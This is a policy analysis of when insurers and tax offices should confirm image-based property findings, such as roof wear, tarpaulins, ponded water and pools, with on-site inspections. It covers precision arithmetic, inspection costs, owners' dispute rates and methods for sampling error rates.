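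It is less clear whether the list covers tools used for planning and farm payments. Building without permission can be a crime, as it is in France, but a tool that only finds sheds doesn't obviously match any of the law enforcement uses on the list. The list also covers systems that decide who can receive "essential public assistance benefits". The preamble's examples of these benefits include social security and housing assistance, which don't closely resemble a payment per hectare of wheat.

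For most property assessments in Europe, the GDPR matters more than the AI Act. It can give an owner the right to have the decision reviewed by a person who can change it, and to show that person an invoice or a recent photograph.

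## When is an on-site inspection worth its cost?

An on-site inspection is worth its cost when a finding has a fair chance of being false and the harm from acting on it would far outweigh the price of the visit. Even accurate software can produce findings with a fair chance of being false, because most roofs are sound and the software has many more chances to flag a good roof by mistake than to catch a bad one.

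### From error rates to precision

Suppose an insurer uses software to assess 100,000 homes, 5% of which have a roof bad enough to disqualify them. The software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. These figures are illustrative, because nobody seems to have published such rates for roof assessments checked against on-site inspections. The software flags 4,500 of the 5,000 bad roofs and 4,750 of the 95,000 acceptable ones. Its precision is therefore 49%, so just over half of the owners facing an adverse decision have an acceptable roof.

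If *b* is the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = (*b* × sensitivity) ÷ (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity))

| Base rate | Specificity | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 5% | 99% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 1% | 99% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 20% | 95% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |

Raising the specificity from 95% to 99% removes four out of five false flags and lifts precision from 49% to 83%. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would lift precision only to 51%. A vendor that advertises only how many bad roofs its software catches leaves out specificity, the figure that matters most to owners of good roofs.

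The base rate matters just as much, and it depends partly on how the insurer defines "disqualifying." If the definition is so strict that only 1% of roofs meet it, software with 99% specificity is again wrong on half of the roofs it flags.

Precision can also fall from one year to the next. Suppose the owners of all 4,500 flagged bad roofs replace them, and another 1,000 roofs wear out by the following year. The same software would then flag 1,350 bad roofs and about 4,925 acceptable ones, for a precision of 22%. Many of the false flags would probably fall on the same streaked but sound roofs as before, unless the insurer had kept a record of what its inspectors found. The French tax office faces the same drop in precision when it searches an area for pools a second time.

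### What a visit costs

Published prices for on-site inspections range from about $30 to $400, depending mostly on how thorough they are. HOVER's *Behind the numbers* assumes that insurers pay about $30 for an exterior inspection and up to $150 for a full interior one. HOVER sells a tool that replaces these inspections, so it has no obvious reason to understate their price.

Contract prices are better evidence, although the available ones are old. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that Citizens, Florida's state-owned insurer of last resort, would pay $150 per visit to check whether homes had the wind protection their owners claimed. InsuranceNewsNet's *Citizens Insurance Hands Out Another No-Bid Contract* later gave an average of $120, including $25 that the contractor kept for managing the work. American consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so a similar visit might now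 cost $180 to $225.

Owners who buy a single inspection pay more. Jerry's *How much does a drone roof inspection cost?* gives a range of $150 to $400, and Angi's *Don't let an insurance rate spike sneak up on you* puts a full home inspection at around $350. Angi says an insurer's own inspection takes 30 to 90 minutes but can be as simple as driving past the house. A $30 visit is probably closer to a drive-by, which can't settle a dispute about the rear slope of a roof.

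The insurer doesn't always pay for an on-site inspection. Citizens provides its own surveys free, but customers pay for the inspection of wiring, heating, plumbing and roof that they typically need when they apply. Connecticut's 2024 notice allows a licensed roofer's report from the owner in place of the insurer's visit. That saves the insurer money, but the owner then pays to correct what may be the insurer's mistake.

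A visit also takes time. In *Faster, More Confident Underwriting Starts with Better Property Data*, iVueit, which sells these visits, promises to send someone within 24 to 72 hours. The promise doesn't cover how long the report takes to finish. If the whole process took two weeks, it would fit within a 60-day notice period but use up about half of a 30-day one. The delay matters more after a storm, when thousands of owners need an inspector at once and a damaged roof may be letting in rain.

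Getting access can be harder than finding an inspector. iVueit says inspectors often can't examine rented or restricted properties. According to Citizens, the owner needn't be present for an exterior inspection if the inspector can reach the whole exterior. A locked gate may therefore require a second trip, which could double the cost.

The cost of an on-site inspection should also include the risk of injury. In a letter to Maryland's insurance regulator, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), the trade group that opposed NCOIL's first model law, lists ladder falls among its reasons for preferring images but gives no injury figures (APCIA, 2025). If one climb in 10,000 led to an injury costing $100,000, injuries would add an average of $10 to the cost of each inspection.

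The inspector often doesn't need to climb. A pilot at the property can fly a drone instead, which removes most of the danger, and APCIA's letter counts this as a "physical inspection". Ohio lawmaker Brian Lampton said an inspector can now launch a drone from the street and save considerable time (NCOIL, 2025).

Asking owners for photographs instead may only transfer the danger to them. David Buono, Pennsylvania's deputy insurance commissioner, told the same meeting about an insurer that planned to do this. He said his 73-year-old father would "absolutely climb on the roof and take pictures". Hiring a professional with a drone is safer, even if the insurer's accounts include only the cost of the drone and not the risk to the owner.

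### What a false finding costs the owner

The largest likely expense is an unnecessary roof replacement. A new roof cost $17,631 on average in 2025, according to Verisk. Linda Bennett of Santa Ana, California, estimated that the roof work State Farm demanded would cost about $20,000, according to SlashGear's *State Farm Drone Leaves Homeowner With $20K Bill After Surprise Roof Inspection*. Nobody has shown that State Farm was wrong about Bennett's roof, so her case shows only what complying might cost.

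An owner who replaces a roof because of a false finding loses less than the full price of the new one, since the old roof would have needed replacing eventually. If the old roof had ten of its 20 years left, the owner has paid for the new one ten years early and lost roughly half its price.

Wes Bissett, who represents independent agents, described a client who lost his cover even after fixing the problem his insurer had raised, according to NCOIL's *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Interim Committee Meeting* (2025). Other owners pay to prove that nothing is wrong. Buono showed lawmakers images of homes whose owners had received cancellation or nonrenewal notices, including one owner who had hired a roofer and been told the roof had nothing wrong with it.

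Joel Laucher of United Policyholders warned NCOIL that nonrenewal can push owners into a "very expensive residual or secondary insurance market". If a policy lapses, the mortgage lender may also bill the owner for lender-placed cover, as happened to the Austin homeowner whom Nationwide dropped.

Estimates of what lender-placed cover costs vary widely. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, says in *Take action when home insurance is cancelled or costs surge* that it can cost twice as much as ordinary cover and usually protects only the lender. Policygenius' *What is force-placed insurance for homeowners?* quotes one and a half to two times from Assurant, a leading seller of these policies, and up to ten times from the National Consumer Law Center. Assurant has a reason to quote a low number and a consumer group to quote the worst case, so "about twice" seems a fair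 working figure. At Policygenius' average premium of $1,754, the homeowner would pay an extra $1,754 a year, or $146 a month.

Force-placed insurance is expensive partly because the insurer lacks information. NerdWallet's *What Is Force-Placed Insurance for Homeowners?* explains that the lender's insurer has no inspection or claims history for the house, so it may be unable to offer a lower rate. An owner with a sound roof can therefore lose cover, and then pay more for its replacement, because nobody inspected the roof. The loan servicer must give at least 45 days' written notice before charging for force-placed cover, so an owner who quickly finds another insurer can avoid most of this expense.

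An owner without a mortgage may go uninsured. People buy insurance because losing a house would ruin them, so a month of cover is worth far more to the owner than the expected loss for that month. If rebuilding the house costs $400,000 and the yearly chance of losing it is one in 2,000, that expected loss is about $17.

A false finding can also stop a sale. A buyer who needs a mortgage can't complete the purchase without insurance, and may withdraw if insurers refuse to cover the house because of its roof. There seem to be no figures on how often this happens.

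### What a missed defect costs everyone else

On-site inspections are meant to catch false findings, but inspectors also miss some real defects. If an inspector wrongly clears a bad roof, the insurer keeps a customer who is likely to cost more than the premium allows for.

These losses are significant. Verisk research cited in Claims Journal's *A Bird's Eye View of Visual Underwriting* (2014) attributed 30% of home insurance claims costs over the previous five years to roof damage. Paul Martin of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies told NCOIL that insured losses from severe storms exceeded $11 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Michigan senator Lana Theis argued at NCOIL that if insurers have to keep homes they consider too risky, "the cost is going to go up for everybody".

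Theis is right about the direction, but premiums had already been rising. Matt Lehman, the lawmaker behind Indiana's statute, replied to Martin's loss figures by pointing to two and a half years of double-digit rate increases. He said many insurers were paying out less in claims and expenses than they collected in premiums.

The cost of missing a defect is the expected extra loss, not the size of a claim. If a worn roof raises the chance of a $20,000 claim by ten percentage points a year, insuring that house for another year costs the insurer an extra $2,000 on average, unless it charges a higher premium.

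### A rule for deciding

These costs fit into one inequality. An inspection is worth ordering if

*q·s·H* − (1 − *q*)·*f·M* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the finding is false, *s* is the chance that the inspector recognises a false finding, and *H* is the harm this avoids. On the other side, *f* is the chance that the inspector wrongly clears a real defect, *M* is the resulting loss and *c* is the cost of the visit.

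Suppose 30 of 100 findings are false, with *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1, *H* = $3,000, *M* = $2,000 and *c* = $150. The inspectors recognise 27 of the false findings, which avoids $81,000 of harm. They also wrongly clear seven of the 70 real defects, at a cost of $14,000. The 100 visits cost $15,000, leaving a net benefit of $52,000.

Rearranging the inequality gives the point at which a visit starts to pay:

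*q* > (*c* + *f·M*) ÷ (*s·H* + *f·M*) = (150 + 200) ÷ (2,700 + 200) ≈ 12%

With these numbers, an inspection is worthwhile whenever more than about one finding in eight is false. For the software with 95% specificity, 51% of findings were false, far above that threshold. At 99% specificity, 17% were false, so inspections would still be worthwhile, but only just. They would no longer be worthwhile once specificity passed about 99.35%.

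The $3,000 figure for harm is an assumption, but not an unreasonable one. If a third of the owners who received a false finding replaced a half-worn roof at Verisk's average price, the harm from that alone would average about $2,900 per false finding. If hardly any did and most settled the matter with a phone call, $3,000 would be far too high. A survey of owners who received nonrenewal letters could narrow the range, but none seems to exist.

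The price of the visit matters less than what the inspector can see. At $400, the top of Jerry's range, the threshold rises only to 21%. But suppose a $30 drive-by identifies only 30% of false findings and wrongly clears 5% of real defects. When half the findings are false, it produces a net benefit of about $370 per visit, compared with $1,100 for the $150 inspection. The drive-by is still better than no visit, but choosing it to save $120 reduces the net benefit by about $730.

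Some of these costs are transfers. When an insurer pays a claim on a worn roof, other policyholders lose the money but the owner receives it. Only damage that a timely repair would have prevented is a net loss. Counting *M* in full therefore leads to somewhat too few visits. With *M* at zero, the threshold would be under 6%.

The same rule can show that a visit is not worth its cost. After officials' desk checks in the French pool trial, fewer than 6% of the owners contacted failed to confirm that their pool was taxable, and the average bill was around €480. Visits would have prevented an average of at most about €29 of wrong tax per owner, which the tax office could have refunded. By contrast, an order to demolish a $50,000 extension would justify a $150 visit even if only one finding in 100 were false.

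### Why insurers will order too few inspections

The insurer decides whether to send an inspector, but it doesn't bear most of the harm from a false finding. It does pay for the visit and for claims on any bad roof the inspector clears. If it counts only the harm to itself from losing a good customer, and puts that at $200, the threshold for an inspection rises from 12% to about 92%.

| Harm counted per false finding | A visit pays if the chance of a false finding exceeds |
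|---|---|
| $3,000 | 12% |
| $1,000 | 32% |
| $500 | 54% |
| $200 | 92% |
| Under about $167 | Never |

When the software's error rate is between 12% and 92%, an inspection benefits people overall but loses money for the insurer that would have to order it. That range covers almost any error rate an insurer is likely to have, since software wrong more than 92% of the time would be useless to it.

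In the example with 100,000 homes, inspecting all 9,250 flagged roofs would cost about $1.4 million. The visits would spare owners $12.8 million of harm, but wrongly cleared roofs would cost $900,000, leaving a net gain of about $10.5 million. The insurer, counting $200 per false finding, would gain only $855,000 and lose $1.4 million overall. Cheaper drones alone wouldn't give it a financial reason to inspect, because even if visits were free, the wrongly cleared roofs would cost it slightly more than it gained from keeping good customers.

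Martin gave the best reply to this argument when he told NCOIL that insurers aim to keep their customers and that losing a good one costs money. A company that spends heavily on advertising and commissions to replace a customer may well lose more than $200. If the loss is $1,000, the threshold falls to 32%, and the insurer in the example would order visits voluntarily.

But many false findings don't lose the insurer a customer. If an owner replaces a sound roof and stays, the insurer keeps the premium and now covers a house with a new roof, so the mistake doesn't harm the insurer and may benefit it. An insurer that wants fewer policies in an area may not mind losing the customer either. Larry Walker, the Georgia senator and insurance agent, told NCOIL he thought insurers were using aerial images as a reason to reduce their exposure in his state. If he is right, the bottom row of the table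 applies to them.

Owners have the opposite incentive because they bear the harm. They would pay $150 for an inspection to avoid a $3,000 loss, especially if they remember having the roof replaced last year. But an owner's inspection helps only if the insurer, which gains little from it, accepts the result. CSAA rejected the inspection Cindy Picos obtained.

An insurer behaves differently when mistakes cost it money, and large-scale on-site inspection is evidently affordable when the insurer keeps the savings. In 2010, for example, Citizens was giving up $700 million a year in discounts for wind protection, and a report had alleged widespread fraud. It planned to reinspect up to 400,000 homes, which could cost $60 million. The visits would have paid for themselves within a year if they had removed about one-twelfth of those discounts. Citizens also expanded its general inspections when its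 policies and claims increased, according to its *Expansion of Property Inspections* (2021).

Governments can make insurers bear more of the harm from false findings, for example by requiring them to reimburse owners for roofers' reports and needless repairs. Each insurer could then decide which on-site inspections are worth their cost. This approach would not work for owners who never learn that a finding was false, which is a reason to require some inspections directly.

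Buono said complaints had dropped significantly since Pennsylvania's notice on physical inspections, though he wanted more time to understand the effect. He said insurers often relax their demands in winter, when owners can't safely fix a roof. The drop is encouraging, but it could also reflect clearer letters or better-chosen images. The drop also doesn't show how many inspections insurers made or how much those inspections cost.

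### The insurers' case for relying on images

Insurers have good reasons for preferring images. An aircraft can photograph thousands of homes in the time it takes to inspect one, and its images show rear slopes that an inspector on the ground may never see. Nobody has to climb a ladder or arrange to be at home. Lower costs help insurers keep premiums down and offer cover in places they might otherwise leave. APCIA also says that images can alert owners to problems they didn't know about, which could let them fix a lifted shingle, for example, before rain gets in.

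The biggest advantage of remote imagery may be how often it is updated. According to APCIA, vendors typically update images of metropolitan areas within six months, while images of rural areas may go 18 months or longer without an update. No insurer could send a person to every house twice a year and remain competitive, because at $150 a visit, inspections would cost $300 per home, or 17% of the average premium reported by Policygenius.

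Remote assessment is also more consistent, because the same software applies the same standard to every roof, whereas trained inspectors often grade the same structure differently. Verisk's *Have home inspections reached a tipping point* suggests that data from aerial images may in future be both more accurate and more consistent than data from traditional inspections. But software that mistakes algae for decay can repeat that mistake on thousands of roofs. An inspector's mistakes are less predictable, so they are less likely to affect every owner whose roof has the same harmless stain.

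The California Assembly's insurance committee compared images with on-site visits in its April 2026 analysis of AB 1559. It accepted that images can be cheaper and less dangerous for inspectors. It also concluded that owners are more likely to notice a visit, and that visits carry less risk of a misreading that harms the owner.

The case against visiting every home is much weaker when applied only to the few that face an adverse decision. At $150 each, about 9% of the average premium, visits to all 100,000 homes in the example would cost $15 million. Visiting only the 9,250 flagged homes would cost $14 per policy if the insurer spread the expense across all its customers. Claims on wrongly cleared roofs would add $9. The total of $23 is 1.3% of the average premium, and the visits would avoid harm worth $128 per policy. Most policyholders would probably accept this cost, since any of them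 could receive a false finding.

The increase in cost depends on whether the insurer can redirect inspections it already makes. Verisk reports that insurers inspect about 10% of properties, which would be 10,000 homes in this example. An insurer could send most of those inspectors to the flagged homes instead and spend little more than before. Nearmap's *How to use property intelligence to optimize property inspections* recommends a similar approach, in which insurers automatically approve low-risk properties and physically inspect higher-risk ones. But if the insurer needs its existing visits for other purposes, such as checking wiring, inspecting every flagged roof would nearly double its inspection budget.

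APCIA told Maryland's regulator that requiring a visit whenever an owner disputes an image "eliminates any cost savings". That may be true of a single disputed case, where the insurer pays for both the image and the visit, but it can't be true of the whole business unless a large share of customers dispute a finding. The insurer in the example would avoid more than 90,000 visits even if every owner of a flagged roof objected.

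APCIA has made similar claims about less demanding requirements. Hilary Segura, one of its lawyers, told NCOIL that explaining how an owner could reverse a decision would make the process so manual that it "eliminates any efficiencies" from aerial images. The association is probably exaggerating the inconvenience, since the savings would have to be very small for a paragraph of advice to wipe them out as completely as a visit to the house would.

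Insurers' willingness to accept legislation is better evidence. The California insurance committee reports that insurers' trade groups dropped their opposition to AB 75, an almost identical predecessor of AB 1559, after negotiations, and were confident that the market could absorb its effects. Verisk continued to oppose AB 75 because of its catastrophe and wildfire models, not the cost of visits. This evidence is limited because the text of AB 1559 let owners request an inspection without clearly requiring the insurer to carry one out. The Assembly's appropriations committee estimated the state's costs at about $130,000 in the first year and $35,000 or less a year after that, but this covered regulators' work, not inspections.

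Gabe Firment feared that small Louisiana insurers would stop using images and inspect every house if the rules became too burdensome. In the example, this would cost more than visiting only the flagged homes, since it would require 100,000 visits instead of 9,250. An insurer might still do it to escape other duties, such as limits on the age of images, or because it fears lawsuits.

Some companies already choose to inspect every property they insure. SageSure, a home insurance provider, says it does this, and contrasts itself with competitors that approve homes "from afar". This is marketing, and a visit costs less relative to the premium where premiums are high. But it suggests that a company can inspect every property and stay in business, and the visits considered here would reach fewer than one home in ten.

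## Which findings need a visit, and when should it happen?

A finding needs a visit when cheaper evidence can't settle it and a mistake would be hard to undo. Of the five common findings discussed below, stained roofs and ponded water are the most likely to need one. The best time for the visit is before the insurer sends a notice, because an owner who receives a mistaken notice may start paying for repairs within days.

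### Before the notice or after it

Pennsylvania's demand for a physical inspection does the most good before any letter goes out, because an owner whose roof is cleared by then never has to defend it. Television reporters at 11 Investigates described a Pennsylvania homeowner named Emerick, who looked for other cover when his insurer was about to drop him over aerial images and learned that he was already "red-flagged". Only one company would consider him, for nearly $1,000 more a year and more than double the deductible. His insurer reinstated the policy after the reporters stepped in. This is one family's experience, but it shows that harm can begin before a nonrenewal takes effect.

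A check made before the notice is sent should leave a record. Suzanne Arena of Alameda received a letter that cited an inspection, but The San Francisco Standard found no evidence that one had taken place. Owners could check whether anyone came if the letter gave the date of the visit and the inspector's name, and included photographs the inspector took.

If the inspector visits after the notice, the owner knows about the problem and can unlock a gate or produce a receipt, but the notice period is already running. Suppose the notice period is 30 days, the owner asks for a visit on day 10 and the inspector reports two weeks later. If the inspector confirms the finding, the owner has six days left to fix the roof. An insurer that prefers to visit after the notice should therefore book the inspector on the day it sends the notice.

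An insurer can ask the owner about a finding before sending a notice or an inspector. The Tennessee Department of Commerce and Insurance and North Carolina's regulator both call it best practice to contact the owner before acting. The insurer could write, "Our photograph from March seems to show a tarpaulin on your roof. Is it still there?" Such a letter costs little and doesn't start any deadline. The French tax office approaches pool owners in much the same way. If the owner doesn't reply, the insurer has learned nothing new and still has to decide whether to send someone.

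### The case for visiting only when the owner objects

Insurers can save most of the cost of visits by visiting only when an owner disputes a finding. Regulators increasingly expect a follow-up, often a physical inspection, before an insurer upholds a disputed decision, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The owner usually knows something about the house that the insurer doesn't, such as when the roof was last replaced, so an objection is a useful sign that a finding may be false.

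The earlier invented example shows how much this can save. Of the 1,000 letters, 300 were wrong, and 40% of the owners with sound roofs objected, as did 5% of those with worn roofs. The table below adds the figures from the cost rule: a visit costs $150, correcting a false finding avoids $3,000 of harm, wrongly clearing a roof costs $2,000, and inspectors judge nine in ten roofs correctly.

| | Visit every flagged roof | Visit only disputed roofs |
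|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 155 |
| False findings corrected (of 300) | 270 | 108 |
| Net benefit | $520,000 | $294,000 |
| Net benefit per visit | $520 | $1,900 |

Each visit is worth more than three times as much when the insurer visits only disputed properties as when it visits everyone, so it makes sense to visit disputed properties first if inspectors are scarce. But visiting only those properties leaves 192 false findings uncorrected, compared with 30 when the insurer visits everyone.

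Most of those 192 belong to owners who did not object. Of the 845 owners who did not object, 180 (21%) have sound roofs. That is well above the 12% at which a visit becomes worthwhile, so visiting these 845 owners would be worthwhile too. The insurer would be right to skip them only if about 70% of owners with sound roofs objected.

### Who objects, and who wins?

There seem to be no published figures on how many owners dispute image-based findings. The best evidence on who uses dispute rights comes from property tax and health insurance.

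In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, owners can appeal the value the assessor puts on their home. The Cook County Treasurer's *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (2025) covers appeals from 2021 to 2023. Owners in areas with a median household income below $50,000 appealed 11% of their assessments, while those in areas above $150,000 appealed 46%. Success rates differed much less, at 38% and 44%. Multiplying the two rates shows that appeals reduced about 4% of all assessments in the poorest areas and 20% in the richest, and nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in how often owners appealed.

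Some of the difference in filing rates has innocent explanations. Condominium associations often appeal for a whole building, which raises the rate in wealthier areas, and the 2021 reassessment had already lowered many values in poorer parts of Chicago. But owners in white neighbourhoods also appealed far more often than those in Black and Latino neighbourhoods with similar incomes.

Two studies of the county differ on who does better after filing an appeal. Avenancio-Leon and Howard (2021), in *The Assessment Gap*, found that minority owners were less likely to win and typically received smaller reductions. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, found that owners who appealed received somewhat larger reductions in neighbourhoods with more minority residents. The studies could both be right, because they cover different years and one compares owners while the other compares neighbourhoods. Both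 found that minority owners, or owners in minority neighbourhoods, appeal less.

An experiment in Indianapolis suggests that owners can be unhappy with their assessments and still not appeal. In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2023) surveyed homeowners and matched their answers to the county's records. Black and Hispanic owners were 75% more likely than others to say they wanted to appeal, but 16% less likely to appeal when they received no help. Only 40% of them had known that they could appeal, compared with 64% of other owners.

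A step-by-step guide raised the share of owners who filed an appeal by 33 percentage points, from about 7%. An insurer could presumably get many more replies by explaining in its letter what to send and where. But the researchers' help led to more successful appeals only among non-minority owners. In a separate test, assessors were less likely to answer minority owners who emailed them for help. So a clear letter can't make up for a reviewer who treats owners unequally.

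AI may help some owners object. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026, *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*) studied 645 households in Dallas County, Texas, that used a website with instructions and evidence for a tax appeal. Adding a chatbot raised the share who filed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%. The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, so the chatbot may have widened the gap in who appeals.

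People object to health insurers' decisions even less often. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied claims. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed. One likely reason for so few appeals is that many people don't know their rights. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

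Overturn rates can be much higher. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance for people covered by Medicare, the American public scheme for older people. They often require a doctor to get permission before treating a patient. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of refusals that year, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9% of all refusals were wrong. The true share could be as high as 98%, because nobody reviewed the other 88.5% of refusals.

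A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was careless. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that the first request may have lacked the required documents. Similarly, a property owner may appeal with a roofer's invoice that the insurer has never seen. KFF also found that in 2025 one large Medicare Advantage insurer reversed more than 90% of the refusals that people appealed, while another reversed 40%.

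The choice of reviewer seems to matter as well. In Philadelphia, owners can ask the city's assessment office to reconsider a value or take the case to a separate board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that since 2014 the board had granted reductions in 65% of its cases and the office in 26%. This is probably partly because the board requires a hearing, which discourages owners with weak cases. *Gender Bias and Property Taxes* (2024), a study of tax hearings, found that women who faced all-female panels received reductions about a third smaller than women who faced all-male panels. The panel's make-up made no such difference for men. The outcome of a disputed roof finding could similarly depend on who reviews the file.

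These rates don't carry over directly to image-based decisions. A tax appeal concerns a home's value, and filing in Cook County is free, so an owner with a fair assessment loses little by trying. Losing home insurance is more serious than a slightly higher tax bill, which should make owners more willing to object. But four in ten homeowners in the Insurance Research Council's survey didn't know that insurers use aerial images, a roofer's report costs money, and Massachusetts owners have no formal appeal to file.

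The finding most likely to apply to roofs is that many people with good grounds for a dispute never file one, and that poorer owners are less likely to file. If an insurer relies on disputes to catch errors, its decisions could become more accurate overall while most of the remaining mistakes fall on the owners least able to contest them. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) describes this effect in property tax, where appeals can make assessments more accurate but harder on owners of cheaper homes.

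Improving the original finding also helps owners who don't appeal. Liu studied a new valuation model that removed about half of the relative over-assessment of cheaper homes in Chicago. Owners of expensive homes still appealed more often and won more, but the appeals left the improvement almost unchanged.

### What can settle a finding without a visit?

Several kinds of evidence cost less than sending an inspector. Each can correct some of the errors described earlier, where the image is wrong or outdated, a person or model misreads it, or it doesn't show what matters.

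| Evidence | Wrong or outdated image | Image misread | Image doesn't show what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer aerial image | Corrects an old image, but not a wrong address | Sometimes, if light or season caused the mistake | Only for things that come and go, such as puddles |
| Permit or receipt | Yes, if it covers the work in question | Sometimes, since a new roof is unlikely to be worn | Shows a roof's age, but not a leak |
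| Owner's dated photographs | Yes | Often, for anything visible from the ground | Sometimes, such as a damp patch in the attic |
| Live video call | Yes | Often, for anything visible from the ground | Sometimes, and the reviewer can ask to see more |
| Drone flight over the house | Yes | Usually | Not for soft decking or most loose flashing |

A newer image is the easiest check to order because the owner doesn't have to do anything. It works well for confirming that a roof has been repaired or debris removed. But if the software has matched the address to the neighbour's house, the newer image will probably show the wrong house too, so a reviewer should compare the existing image with the parcel map before ordering another.

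Permits and receipts are good evidence of a change. The Massachusetts Division of Insurance gives the example of an owner who answers a finding of "wear and tear" with a roofing company's receipt for a roof replaced two years earlier. The lack of a permit is much weaker evidence that nothing changed, because small repairs often don't need one and some owners never apply.

Owners can quickly take photographs that show a branch or a shed from the side. The insurer should ask for a wide shot that includes the house number and then a close view, both taken from the ground or a window. During a video call, a reviewer can ask the owner to turn the camera towards the chimney or walk up to the attic. A call makes it harder to pass off an old picture as new, but owners who don't have a smartphone or can't spare the time need another way to respond.

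Flying a drone at the property counts as an on-site inspection, but it can replace climbing onto the roof when the rear slopes need checking and the owner can't photograph them safely.

Easily obtained evidence is better for clearing a property than for condemning it. A dated receipt for a new roof should settle the matter, but a missing receipt doesn't show that the roof is worn. In Maine, owners can request a hearing about a nonrenewal, and the Maine Bureau of Insurance says that many of these disputes end before the hearing once the owner supplies better information. Maryland requires insurers whose images are unclear or outdated to investigate further before dropping the owner, according to NerdWallet.

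### Five findings and the checks they need

The right check depends on how ambiguous the image is, how soon it goes out of date, how severe and reversible the harm from a mistake would be, and how urgent the problem is if the finding is true.

| Finding | Can one image settle it? | Does it go out of date quickly? | Harm if wrong | Urgency if true | Sufficient check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared pool | Usually | No | Small, refundable | Low | Desk review and a letter |
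| Roof staining | No | Sometimes, after cleaning | Large if cover ends | Low | None if the stain is cosmetic; otherwise a close inspection |
| Tarpaulin on a roof | Usually | Yes | Large if cover ends | High | A call, then a receipt or photograph; a visit if nobody answers |
| Overhanging limb | Only partly | Yes, after pruning | Permanent if the owner fells the tree | Low, unless the limb is failing | Photographs from the ground |
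| Ponded water | No | Yes, within days | Large if cover ends | Moderate | Rainfall records and a later image; a drone or roof inspection before cover ends |

For an undeclared pool, a desk check and a letter like those in France are enough, because the tax office can refund a mistaken bill. A visit makes sense if the owner says the pool is removable or much smaller than it looks, and photographs don't show whether this is true.

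Before checking a stain, an insurer should ask whether the stain, if confirmed, would justify the decision. In Connecticut, cosmetic marks alone don't justify a nonrenewal, so an insurer that has found only a streak can drop the finding without paying for a visit. If it suspects decay beneath the streak, someone needs to examine the shingles closely, on the roof or with a drone. This inspection should happen before the notice, because dark streaks are rarely urgent and the owner could otherwise spend thousands of dollars on a sound roof.

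A tarpaulin is easier to recognise, and it often means water could get in. But tarpaulins are temporary, so an image from last spring is weak evidence of the roof's condition today. The insurer should first check its claims files, since the owner may have already reported the damage and be waiting for the insurer to pay for the repair. It can then phone the owner to find out whether a roofer has finished the work. The risk of a leak is a reason to call the same day, but it doesn't make an old image more reliable. If nobody answers, a visit is worthwhile, because the house may be empty after a storm, with rain coming in.

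An overhead photograph can show that a limb crosses the roofline but not how far above the roof it is. A branch five metres above the roof looks much like one scraping the shingles, and a shadow can look like either. An inspector can safely photograph the gap from the lawn, or from the street in a $30 drive-by if the tree is visible from there. If the insurer wants the owner to fell the tree, a tree specialist should examine it on site first, because felling can't be undone.

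One photograph can't show how long water has stood on a roof. The cheapest check is to look up the rainfall for the two days before the photograph. If it rained, the image doesn't support the finding. If it didn't, the water has probably stood long enough to matter, and a second image taken a few dry days after the next rain can confirm this. A visit also has to take place a few dry days after rain, because an inspector who arrives during a dry month will see no puddle even on a roof that drains badly. Before ending cover, the insurer should send someone onto the roof, or at least send a drone, to look for a sagging surface or a blocked drain.

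Whether a finding needs a visit can depend as much on the planned decision as on the finding itself. If an insurer wants to add $50 to the premium because of a tree limb or a stain, a $150 visit costs more than the mistake would, so a letter with the photograph and a simple way to correct errors is enough. If the insurer wants to end the policy because of the same stain, the finding needs a much better check.

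### How an organisation can measure its own error rate

An insurer or tax office can learn how often its findings are wrong by inspecting a random sample of flagged properties. It must draw the sample before it knows which owners will object, and record the results as carefully for owners who don't object as for those who do.

Inspectors shouldn't see the scores. They will soon realise if every house on their list is flagged, so the list should mix flagged and unflagged houses in random order. Every inspector should fill in the same form for every roof. A second inspector should assess some of the roofs separately to show how often inspectors disagree.

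Four hundred visits give a fairly precise answer. If *p* is the overturn rate and *n* is the number of flagged properties inspected, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For an overturn rate of 50% and 400 visits, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 400) = 0.049, or about five percentage points. If inspectors overturn 200 of the 400 findings, the rate for all the insurer's findings is probably between 45% and 55%. The margin is widest at 50% and shrinks to about three points for a rate of 10%. It is nearly the same whether the insurer has flagged 9,000 homes or 90,000. At $150 a visit, the sample would cost $60,000, or 60 cents per policy for an insurer with 100,000 homes.

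Splitting the sample by kind of finding makes the estimates less precise. If the 400 cases include 100 each of four kinds, the margin of error for each is about ten percentage points. A sample of that size could still show that tarpaulin findings are nearly always right and staining findings are usually wrong.

Missed visits can add more uncertainty than sampling error. Suppose inspectors can't get access to 80 of the 400 houses and overturn half of the other 320 findings. The overturn rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on the condition of the 80 roofs nobody saw. Inspectors should therefore return to a locked house instead of replacing it with one that is easier to access.

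The insurer also has to allow for the inspectors' own mistakes. If inspectors recognise a share *s* of the false findings and wrongly clear a share *f* of the real defects, the true error rate is:

error rate = (overturn rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

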